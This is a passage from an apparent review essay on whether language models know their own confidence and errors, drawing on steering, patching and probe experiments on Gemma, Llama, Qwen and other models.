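The first experiment used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a hidden state. To get the direction, the researchers averaged the hidden states for 25 answers with the highest rating and subtracted the average for 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference should reflect confidence more than correctness. Adding this direction at the line break raised the ratings on new questions and subtracting it lowered them, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon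 that ends the prompt worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

In the second experiment, called patching, the researchers replaced the tokens of the answer with averages from other prompts. This removed the information about what Gemma had answered, and confident ratings fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state at one token in one layer. Restoring it at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, but restoring it at the next token recovered none.

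Both results could also occur if the line break stored only the content of the answer, which the model evaluated later. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues copied the hidden state at the line break from a question with a low rating into the run for a question with a high rating, without changing the text. The high rating fell, and copying in the other direction raised the low rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings produced smaller changes, so the line break seems to carry information about confidence itself.

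Finally, they blocked attention between particular tokens to trace how information moves through the model. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and the answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking its attention to an irrelevant token. With a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21%, mostly in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, in layers 22 to 28. The order of the layers suggests that information moves from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

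These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that Gemma computes its rating from scratch at the end of the prompt. They are weaker evidence that the line break is the main route for information from the answer to the rating. When the researchers used the long prompt and stopped every later token from attending to the answer, 70% of ratings changed. When they let only the line break attend to the answer, 40% still changed, so much of the information must travel another way. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, replacing the state at the line break with an average had no effect, apparently because the reasoning text before the answer contained the same information.

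Kumaran and colleagues also describe the evaluation as automatic, meaning that it happens whether or not anyone later asks for a rating. But they begin their prompt by telling Gemma that it will see a question with an answer it gave earlier, which suggests that a review is coming. The signal forms before the request for a rating but may not form when the model is simply answering a user.

### Is the rating just the answer probability?

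If a rating were the answer probability put into words, the two should rise and fall together. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the log-probabilities Gemma gave to each token of its answer and summarised them in six ways, such as the average and the lowest. Together, the six summaries explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. The hidden state at the line break explained another 38% when added to them. For comparison, Gemma's rating of the same answer under a differently ordered prompt explained 40%.

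Interventions at the token just before the answer support the same conclusion. The hidden state there directly produces the probabilities for the answer's first token, but steering it, restoring it or replacing it with an average did not change the confidence ratings.

This comparison isn't decisive, though, because a model can split the probability of one answer across different wordings. If Gemma gives "Fincher" and "David Fincher" 45% each, a rating that followed the combined 90% would seem almost unrelated to the log-probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues didn't sample many answers and group them by meaning, so they have ruled out a simple readout of token probabilities but not a readout of semantic confidence. Their regression was also linear, so a nonlinear relation between log-probabilities and ratings could be mistaken for extra information in the hidden state.

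The separate evaluation was no better than log-probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for log-probability. Some of what the ratings add to the log-probabilities may therefore be unrelated to correctness, such as how familiar the answer sounds. To show that the addition is knowledge, researchers would have to find that the ratings and log-probabilities together predict correctness better than the log-probabilities alone, which two separate AUROC figures can't establish. The model may also lose information when it produces the rating. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes of hidden states consistently outperformed the stated confidence of open models.

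The link between stated confidence and answer probability is also weak in models other than Gemma. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on eight tasks with fixed answer options. Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135, which corresponds to less than 2% of the variance. The correlation is low partly because the stated figures cluster near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to compare.

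### Detecting errors

A stored evaluation would be more useful if the model could also use it to catch mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma answer trivia questions and rate its answers, then showed it each answer, asked whether it was correct, and let it answer again. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and rejected 32% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt.

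Log-probabilities were no better than chance at predicting which wrong answers Gemma would reject, with an AUROC of 0.48. Gemma's earlier confidence ratings reached 0.74, and a linear probe of the hidden state at the line break reached 0.96. The same signal therefore seems to lie behind both the rating and the decision to accept or reject an answer.

A model relying on answer probability alone could still find errors. Its most probable answer may have a probability of only 30%, and the model could reject the answer as probably wrong on that basis. So the researchers' argument that such a model could never find an error, because it always chooses the most probable answer, fails. The AUROC of 0.48 supports their case better, because it shows that the log-probabilities didn't govern the rejections. But the 0.96 measures how well the hidden state predicts Gemma's verdict, which is often wrong.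 A signal that drives the verdict would predict it well even if the signal were a poor guide to whether the answer is correct.

### Does confidence affect the decision to answer?

If a model's confidence affects what it does, the model should decline to answer when its confidence is low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four post-trained models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options, then the same questions with a fifth option to abstain. The researchers measured confidence from the first round, so the option to abstain couldn't influence the measurements.

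GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. The probability it had given its chosen option in the first round was by far the best predictor of abstention. Its effect was about ten times that of question difficulty, which was measured by how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs with the options in different orders.

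Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after controlling for answer probability and difficulty, although it was worse than answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that the ratings reflect more than verbal habit, which would not explain why the models abstained more often on questions they had rated low. But the result is a correlation, and something else could both lower the rating and make the model abstain.

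To test whether confidence affects how often Gemma abstains, the researchers steered the model towards higher or lower confidence. They derived the steering direction by comparing prompts on which Gemma's best answer was far ahead of the abstain option with prompts on which the two were close. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. They attribute 67% of the effect to confidence shifting from the abstain option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how Gemma turns confidence into a decision.

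The steering clearly controls abstention, but the 67% figure does little to explain why. Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option had more probability than any real answer. The "confidence shift" is the change in the gap between these probabilities, so it is nearly the same as the decision it is supposed to explain. The steering direction comes from the same gap, and it could represent a tendency to answer rather than an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. A better test would use a direction built from confidence ratings in prompts that never mention abstaining.

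The accuracy figures also suggest that the steering did more than adjust a well-informed estimate. Gemma got 59.2% of its answers right when steered to answer a third of the questions, and 53.7% when steered to answer nearly all of them. If the larger set included all the questions in the smaller one, about half of the added answers were right, so Gemma had withheld answers that were only slightly less accurate than those it gave.

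The models also followed explicit confidence thresholds only loosely. When the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence fell below a threshold, it abstained more as the threshold rose. But on questions where its rescaled answer probability was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma rarely abstained under the original instruction, so the researchers tested 20 paraphrases and used the one with the highest abstention rate. With 13 of the 20, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

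Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma contained information about correctness beyond these confidence measures. The hidden state just before the answer predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for answer probability. Any information it contained about correctness beyond the two confidence measures predicted abstention no better than chance. They conclude that abstention depends on confidence signals and not on "privileged access to answer correctness".

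### What pushes stated confidence up?

Most ratings are high, and a signal that responds to the answer doesn't explain why. *Wired for Overconfidence* traced this to a small part of the network in two instruction-tuned models, one from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama 3.2, each with about 3 billion parameters. The researchers measured each model's preference for high ratings as the average logit of figures such as 90 minus that of figures such as 10. They took questions the model had got wrong, replaced its answer with the correct one, and worked out which connections accounted for the change in this preference.

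The analysis included only cases in which the correct answer lowered the preference for high ratings, to isolate the confidence a model attaches to its own mistakes. About 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, accounted for most of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings.

Another test on the Qwen model replaced the wrong answer with other text. For example, the model had answered "architect" to the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?"

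| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Example | Change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Another name for the correct answer | political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Whether the replacement answer was true made almost no difference. "Board game" lowered confidence about as much as "politician" did, so these connections seem to respond to whether the answer is the model's own. The choice of questions limits this conclusion, because the correct answer lowered confidence on all of them. On questions where the correct answer raised confidence, the ten most important components were entirely different. Some other part of the network may therefore respond to the truth but often be outweighed by the overconfidence circuit.

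Weakening the circuit reduced the overconfidence. On questions about obscure facts, it lowered the Llama model's calibration error from 0.570 to 0.063 at strength 0.5 and to 0.020 at strength 0.6. But the Brier score, which also depends on discrimination, worsened from 0.146 to 0.161 between these two settings. Since the answers didn't change, the stronger intervention must have removed some of the information that separated right answers from wrong ones.

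*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* found a similar default in Qwen3-4B, a post-trained model. The researchers used short stories whose clues either determine which box holds an object or leave two boxes possible. They then used an analysis tool to extract features, which are patterns of activity in the hidden states, and selected those that promote words such as "might". On stories where the model had hedged correctly, suppressing the top 20 of these features cut the share of hedged replies from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the top 20 features for certainty had no effect on replies that were correctly certain. The model seems to write assertively unless a few specific features prevent it.

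Strengthening the same features corrected about 94% of the replies that should have contained a hedge and 30 of the 82 that should have said "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 replies on a numerical scale from 1 to 5. So in this model, the features that produce hedges have almost no influence on numerical confidence ratings. The uncertainty in these stories comes from the clues rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge, so the experiment tests how the model expresses uncertainty but doesn't test how it detects its own errors.

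### Evidence from base models

The experiments on the line break, abstention and inflated confidence all used post-trained models. These models had been trained to answer as assistants, and in some cases perhaps to assess answers, so that training may have produced the evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues found. The evidence from base models is much more limited.

Zhang and colleagues put two solved examples in the prompt to get base models to state a confidence. These stated confidences were better calibrated than those of the instruction-tuned models, with an average calibration error of 0.191 compared with 0.287. But they matched the models' answer probabilities no more closely. The average correlation across questions was 0.118 for base models and 0.172 for instruction-tuned ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The mismatch between stated confidence and answer probabilities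 therefore seems to exist before post-training, which then adds overconfidence. Smaller base models mostly gave ratings of 8 or 10 out of 10, while larger ones gave more varied ratings.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained two linear probes on the internals of a base model, Qwen2.5-7B. One predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. On new questions, the first probe explained 55% of the variance in accuracy and the second explained 85% of the variance in stated confidence. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, and Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence separately.

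The angle is weak evidence for this. Hidden states in this model have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are nearly always close to perpendicular. Even probes for related quantities can be nearly perpendicular, because many directions can predict the same thing. The better evidence is that the base model's stated confidence was poorly calibrated even though its hidden states contained information about its accuracy.

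Miao and Ungar also took steering directions from base models and applied them to the instruction-tuned versions. The instruction-tuned Qwen model's average stated confidence was 88% without steering and ranged from 39% to 99% with it. So base models already have a direction for sounding more or less sure, and it still works after post-training. But the directions came from prompts that instructed the model to express different levels of confidence, so they may reflect tone more than any assessment of the answer.

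In most of this work, Miao and Ungar asked the model for a confidence without an answer, so they couldn't test for a signal that forms after the model answers. Nobody seems to have repeated the patching and swap experiments on a base model, although the base version of Gemma 3 27B is public. *Wired for Overconfidence* also leaves comparing models before and after post-training to future work.

### Self-knowledge or an estimate of how sure a writer would sound?

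We would expect self-knowledge to produce a signal before anyone asks for a rating, but text prediction could also produce one. In human text, a hedge, a confirmation or a correction often follows an answer. To predict what comes next, a model would benefit from estimating, as soon as the answer ends, how sure its writer is and whether the next person will object. Post-training could then teach the model to convert this estimate into a rating.

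Such an estimate would fit nearly everything that Kumaran and colleagues found. It would form right after the answer, determine the rating, and carry over when researchers swapped it between questions. It would also be only loosely related to the model's log-probabilities, because a writer's confidence doesn't depend on them. The 10% figure is therefore evidence against a simple readout of answer probability, but it doesn't favour self-knowledge over imitation of confidence language.

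To rule out imitation, researchers need cases in which the model's accuracy differs from the confidence a writer would express. They could use questions that people answer confidently and wrongly but the model answers correctly. They could also train a model on new facts stated without confidence language, then check whether the signal after the answer rises for those facts and stays the same for similar facts it hasn't learned. None of these experiments used either method.

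Some results narrow down what the signal could be. When Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma wrong answers that it hadn't written, it rejected them more reliably than its own mistakes, and most reliably when they had nothing to do with the question. The signal at the line break also predicted Gemma's later responses to these answers. These results suggest that the signal reflects a general judgement of how well an answer fits a question. Such a judgement may well rest on information about the world, but it doesn't require information about how the model arrived at its own answer.

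The best candidate for self-knowledge is a signal that predicts whether Gemma will correct its own mistakes. In 856 cases, Gemma's first answer was wrong and it gave a different one on the second attempt. Its ratings couldn't predict whether the new answer would be right, but its hidden state after the first answer could, with an AUROC of 0.61. How sure a writer sounds about a wrong answer shouldn't reveal much about whether Gemma's next attempt will succeed. The signal also remained useful when the researchers controlled for P(IK), the prediction made from the question alone, so it doesn't seem to measure only how hard the question is for Gemma.

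But an AUROC of 0.61 is not far above chance, and some wrong answers may be easier for any model to correct, for instance because they are close to the right one. When the researchers supplied the first answer instead of Gemma, the AUROC rose to between 0.81 and 0.86. But then the second answer is often Gemma's first real attempt at the question, so predicting a correction is close to predicting whether Gemma knows the answer. Using another model's hidden states to predict Gemma's corrections would show how much of the signal is specific to Gemma.

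## What do probes of hidden states detect?

The probe that predicted Gemma's verdicts on its own answers with an AUROC of 0.96 only had to predict the model's next output. Correctness probes have the harder task of predicting whether an answer is right. Since 2023, researchers have used them to argue that models' hidden states contain information about errors that the answers don't show. Later work suggests that many of these probes detect something else, such as whether the model is recalling a stored association.

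### How a correctness probe works

To train a correctness probe, researchers ask a model many questions and label each answer +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. They record the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token, such as the last token of the answer, and leave the model itself unchanged. A linear probe has one weight for each number in h. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, choose the weights θ and a constant b that minimise

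(1/N) Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ(θ · hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

Here yᵢ is the label of answer i, and the last term keeps the weights small so that the probe doesn't memorise its training answers. The score θ · h + b is high for answers whose hidden states resemble those of right answers. The researchers then measure AUROC on new questions.

A high AUROC shows that hidden states differ between right and wrong answers in a way that a simple rule can detect, but it doesn't show what the difference is. In the earlier example of capital cities and obscure birth dates, a probe that detected only the topic of each question would have an AUROC of 0.81, even though it would have no information about any particular answer. A high AUROC also doesn't show that the model uses the difference when it answers. A fair test therefore compares the probe with simpler scores, especially the answer probability, and includes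 kinds of questions that were not in the probe's training set.

### The early claim

Azaria and Mitchell made the claim well known in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They ran short true and false statements on six topics through two base models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B. They then trained a small neural network on the hidden states for five topics and tested it on the sixth, as *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes. The network could predict which statements on the new topic were true. But the researchers supplied the statements, so the experiment didn't test whether a model's hidden states reveal its own mistakes.

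*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) tested that with two base models and two instruction-tuned ones, all answering in free text. The probe's performance depended on which token it was applied to. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the most informative token is the end of "Hartford". For the instruction-tuned Mistral model on trivia, the probe's AUROC was 0.85 at that position and 0.71 at the last token of the reply.

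Each cell of the table gives the AUROC of the best score based on token probabilities or logits, followed by the AUROC of the probe at the end of the exact answer.

| Model | Trivia | Resolving pronouns | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.85, 0.84 | 0.58, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.96 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.53, 0.91 | 0.78, 0.96 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.59, 0.92 | 0.75, 0.92 |
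| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.79, 0.83 | 0.65, 0.93 | 0.89, 0.95 |

On trivia, the probes did no better than the base models' own probabilities. They beat the instruction-tuned models' probabilities, but mainly because those probabilities were less informative; the probes scored about the same on both kinds of model. This fits the evidence that post-training distorts a model's probabilities but leaves much of the underlying information in place. On the other two tasks, the base models' hidden states contained a good deal of information that their probabilities didn't reflect.

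Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. Accuracy rose overall, and by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions. They conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still consistently give a wrong one. For example, asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the instruction-tuned Mistral model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct answer, "Blaenavon", once. The largest gains may overstate the probe's advantage, because the researchers grouped the questions by how often the model was right. In a group where a wrong answer is always the most common one, choosing the most common answer fails by definition, so almost any other method looks good by comparison.

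Repeated errors were the hardest to recognise. In the base models, a probe's AUROC was about 0.90 for identifying trivia questions that received many different answers, but only 0.59 for identifying questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

### Errors that resemble recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why some errors are hard to detect. Names that often occur together in training text become associated in the model, whether or not a particular sentence about them is true. "Barack Obama" often appears near "Chicago", where he taught law. This association helps a model complete a true sentence about his career, but it can also lead the model to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". (The paper's example of a true completion, that Obama studied in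 Chicago, is false.) Other errors arise because the model has little or no information about the subject. Given "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", it might produce "Portland" without any link between the two names.

The researchers turned facts from Wikidata into 12,293 sentences to complete and took each model's most likely completion. They used LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, which are the names of base models. To sort the wrong answers, they ran each prompt a second time and blocked attention to the subject's name, so that later tokens couldn't draw information from it. They then compared the probabilities P for the next token in the normal run with the probabilities Q in the blocked run, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

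JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is zero if blocking changes nothing. Suppose the model gives "Chicago" 80% normally and 5% when it can't attend to "Barack Obama". Counting all other answers as one, the divergence is 0.33 nats. If "Portland" falls only from 10% to 8% without "Brenda Johnston", the divergence is 0.0006.

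Cheang and colleagues called a wrong answer associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so about one error in six was associated.

Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct answers. The same layers and tokens mattered for both, and a similar amount of information flowed from the subject to the end of the prompt. By layer 25, the hidden states at the last token had spread out for both, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 within each group. The hidden states for unassociated errors were more alike, at about 0.5, because little information about the individual subject had reached that token.

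The researchers then trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested them on 200 of each. They compared the probes with two simpler scores, the probability of the answer and the subject's popularity, measured by views of its Wikipedia page.

| AUROC for telling errors from correct answers | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
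|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of the subject's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe of attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probe of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The probes mostly missed associated errors, as expected if they detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. If they detected truth, they should detect both kinds of error about equally well, since both are false.

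Training the model to refuse gave a similar result. The researchers trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse 1,000 questions it had answered with unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. It then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, so it was no more likely to refuse questions that had led to associated errors than ones it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that had led to such errors.

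The sorting test accounts for some of the contrast. It labels an error as associated if the error depends on the subject at least as much as the average correct answer does, so any signal related to that dependence will have trouble separating these errors from correct answers. Cheang and colleagues point out that the other internal similarities did not follow automatically from the sorting. The cutoff is also uneven because the study applied it only to errors, although many correct answers must fall below it too. Still, the study shows that many errors come from the same process as correct recall, and that a probe tested on a mixture of errors can appear to work well while missing most errors of this kind.

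The last-token probe still reached 0.69 on LLaMA's associated errors, where answer probability was no better than chance. The hidden states therefore contain some signal that recall doesn't explain, but it is too weak to detect errors reliably.

### Several signals in one model

If a model had a single signal of correctness for all subjects, a probe trained on trivia should also work on mathematics. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) looked for such a signal in six base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For each of 16 question sets, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state before the answer to predict whether the model would answer correctly.

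Most probes beat chance on the dataset they were trained on. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy ranged from 58% on school mathematics problems to 76% on questions about named entities. On other datasets, they usually fell to near chance, except when the tasks were similar, such as different collections of mathematics problems. The probe directions for different datasets were nearly perpendicular. These angles are weak evidence, as they were for Miao and Ungar's probes, but the failure to transfer is stronger evidence.

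Cohen and colleagues compare these accuracies with a chance level of 50%, which is the right baseline only if a test set contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On questions that a model gets wrong 80% of the time, a probe that always predicted an error would be 80% accurate. They also find no benefit from model size, and the average accuracies of 67%, 68% and 69% for Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters support this. Their claim that instruction tuning helps has weaker support, because the average rose only for Llama 3.1 8B, from 69% to 73%, and stayed at 72% for Qwen3-14B.

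Azizian and colleagues found similar limits in three post-trained models. Their probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but not between those sets and biology or mathematics questions. Even a probe trained on six sets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that seventh set. Orgad and colleagues had found that probes often scored above chance on new tasks but seldom outperformed the model's logits. Some apparent transfer may therefore come from information already visible in the model's output.

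There is also some evidence for a general signal. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on one domain transferred poorly to others, but a single probe trained on all their domains together performed well. They conclude that both general and domain-specific directions exist. The joint probe alone can't establish this, since it might combine several specific directions. Azizian and colleagues had found that adding up the weights of separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on everything. Ying and colleagues provide better evidence with experiments that removed directions from the hidden states. They could isolate some directions that all domains shared, some that only a few shared, and some specific to one.

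They also found that post-training changes how these directions relate to each other, so a probe that fails to transfer in a post-trained model may still transfer in its base model. Even so, the results from base models indicate that a probe's success on one kind of question doesn't show that the model has a general internal signal of whether its answers are correct.

### Changes in wording

Probes can also fail when only the wording changes. Levinstein and Herrmann, cited by Azizian and colleagues, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and found that accuracy dropped by about 20% when the statements contained negations. The model's hidden states may no longer separate true statements from false ones, or they may separate them along a direction the probe didn't learn.

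Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, distinguished these causes by training a new probe on each altered version of the statements. They tested ten models, most of them post-trained, including the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B. In the model they examined most closely, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, negation did not hurt the new probes' performance, which suggests that the problem with negation lay in the old probes. But typos, unusual word order and translation into French or Spanish all made true and false statements harder to separate, even for probes trained on such text. Performance fell just as steeply on questions that the model normally answered correctly. Some of these changes may remove information as well as make the text less familiar, since a typo in a name can make it unclear who the statement is about. The effect of translation is harder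 to explain, because it lowered performance without making the text less predictable to the model.

Other failures are repairable. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, trained probes on instruction-tuned models that had to say whether a proposed answer was correct. When they changed the question to whether the answer was *incorrect*, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.650. To repair this, they compared hidden states for the same answer under different instructions. The differences lay mostly along a few directions, which they collected in a matrix E. They then replaced the probe's weights w with

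(I − EEᵀ)w,

which removes the part of w that lies along those directions. AUROC returned to 0.802. The disruption came late in the network. Halfway through the layers, the probes worked equally well for both questions, and the difference appeared as the model prepared to say "yes" or "no". So a probe's failure under new wording may show only that it picked up how the model must phrase its verdict along with the verdict itself.

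### Truth or the model's own judgement?

The repaired probes could still be detecting the model's verdict on an answer rather than whether the answer is correct. When Jang and colleagues trained the probes on the model's own yes-or-no verdicts, the probes predicted new verdicts with a median AUROC of 0.924. A model's verdicts usually match the truth, so a probe trained to predict correctness may be detecting either one.

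Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two with four instruction-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from mathematics and from films, where the model had to name the actor in a role. Lu sampled eight answers to each question, kept one right and one wrong answer where possible, and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. Only confident verdicts counted. This gives four groups, shown here for the question "What is 14 × 14?":

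| Answer | The model accepts it | The model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| 196 (right) | A | B |
| 197 (wrong) | C | D |

Let μ be the average hidden state of a group, recorded at the end of the answer, before the request for a verdict. Lu defined a direction for truth and one for the model's judgement:

truth = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

judgement = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)].

Their sum is μ_A − μ_D, the difference between right answers that the model accepts and wrong answers that it rejects. A probe trained on such cases could be detecting either truth or the model's judgement. Groups B and C can be used to distinguish the two, because a probe of truth should rank a rejected 196 above an accepted 197, while a probe of judgement should rank the 197 higher.

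Lu took directions from one subject and tested them on B and C in the other. The judgement direction predicted the model's verdicts in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The truth direction's AUROCs for predicting correctness were between 0.167 and 0.441, so it ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. Even a simple difference between all right and all wrong answers, calculated without the verdicts, followed the model's judgement in every test.

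This is good evidence that correctness probes share the model's mistakes, but it can be explained without a separate signal for "I accept this answer". Suppose the hidden states contain one imperfect signal of correctness, and both the verdict and the probe depend on it. Where that signal is misleading, the verdict will be wrong and the probe will tend to be wrong too. Groups B and C contain only answers that the verdict got wrong. Lu accepts that the judgement could reflect an attempt to assess correctness, and notes that the selected cases don't show how common these conflicts are in ordinary use.

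Some probes pick the right answer when the model doesn't. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes on two instruction-tuned models to pick the right option. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, the probes' accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher than the models'. On most tests of ordinary knowledge, the gain was less than half a point.

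The gains appeared mostly on tests where the correct answers follow a pattern that a probe can learn, such as the frequent "no" on TruthfulQA. If the models often had the right answer internally and failed to give it, we would expect at least some gain on ordinary knowledge too. The probes also did well on a test of social bias, where the correct answer to about half the questions was that the text didn't contain the answer. Llama chose that option in only 13% to 27% of cases, and the probe chose it in 38% to 51%. The probes may therefore have learned what sort of answer is usually correct on each test, although they could do this only if the hidden states distinguished such answers from the rest.

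### What a recall signal means for the two views

A signal of recall is information about the model itself. Whether the model has stored anything about Brenda Johnston isn't clear from the prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", but it is largely clear from the hidden states. The finding also seems to hold for base models, so it doesn't depend on training a model to assess its answers. This supports the view that calibration reflects more than copied phrases. It is less clear how much of the signal is self-knowledge, because the popularity of the subject alone detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.93 for the best probe. Much of the signal may be how hard the question is for models in general, which can be tested by comparison with another model's probe.

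A recall signal could also produce good calibration without any information about which recalled answers are true. For the most popular subjects in Cheang and colleagues' data, 52% of LLaMA's answers were correct and 14% were associated errors, so about 79% of the answers in these two groups were correct. A model that gave each of these answers a probability of 79% would be perfectly calibrated on them, but it would be as confident that Obama was born in Chicago as it was of the true answers. The errors most likely to escape detection are also about the subjects people ask about most.

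The imitation view correctly predicts that models will be confidently wrong where human text points strongly to a falsehood. But a model can make an associated error without imitating people who made it. Few people write that Obama was born in Chicago, and most of the text that links the two names is true, so the model may have combined true statements into a false one. The attention-blocking test can't distinguish such an error from a myth that the model has read many times, since both depend strongly on the subject. Researchers could separate them by taking a model whose training text is public and counting how often the text states the wrong answer and how often it only mentions both names together.

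## Does a model know its own limits or only which questions are hard?

Models and people tend to miss the same questions, so a predictor that has learned only which questions are hard will look self-aware. The popularity of a question's subject, which isn't a fact about any model, predicted many of LLaMA's errors well. To show self-knowledge, a model has to predict its own success better than an outsider can.

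### How difficulty passes for self-knowledge

Kadavath and colleagues wrote in a 2022 footnote that a model trained to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question, could instead be learning "how hard is this question in general?"

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that does badly on history but has plenty of information about Abraham Lincoln. A predictor that has only learned to recognise the topic will predict that the model fails on questions about Lincoln too.

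Dates can have the same effect. Some tests mix easy questions about older events with questions about events after the training text ends. A classifier can do well on such a test by noticing that a question mentions 2025. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends adding obscure questions about older events, which the model often gets wrong, and training a second classifier only on features of the question's text, such as its year, field, length and keywords. A probe of hidden states counts as evidence about the model only to the extent that it beats this second classifier.

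That control accounts for difficulty only as far as the chosen features capture it. Another language model is a stronger control because its hidden states represent much more about a question than its length and topic.

Psychologists have faced the same problem with people. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986), in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, asked students general-information questions and compared each student's own feeling of knowing an answer with two outside predictors, the typical feeling of knowing for that question and the question's difficulty. Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993), in *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, asked 106 people to predict which of the answers they had failed to recall they would later recognise, and tested whether private access to their own memory improved these predictions.

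### Two base models with different training data

Kadavath and colleagues made the first comparison of this kind for language models. They used two 12-billion-parameter base models with the same architecture. One had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They trained each model to predict P(IK) from its own record on TriviaQA, then looked at the test questions that only one of the two answered correctly.

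| Which model answered correctly | Mean P(IK) from model A | Mean P(IK) from model B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A (650 questions) | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B (826 questions) | 0.408 | 0.477 |

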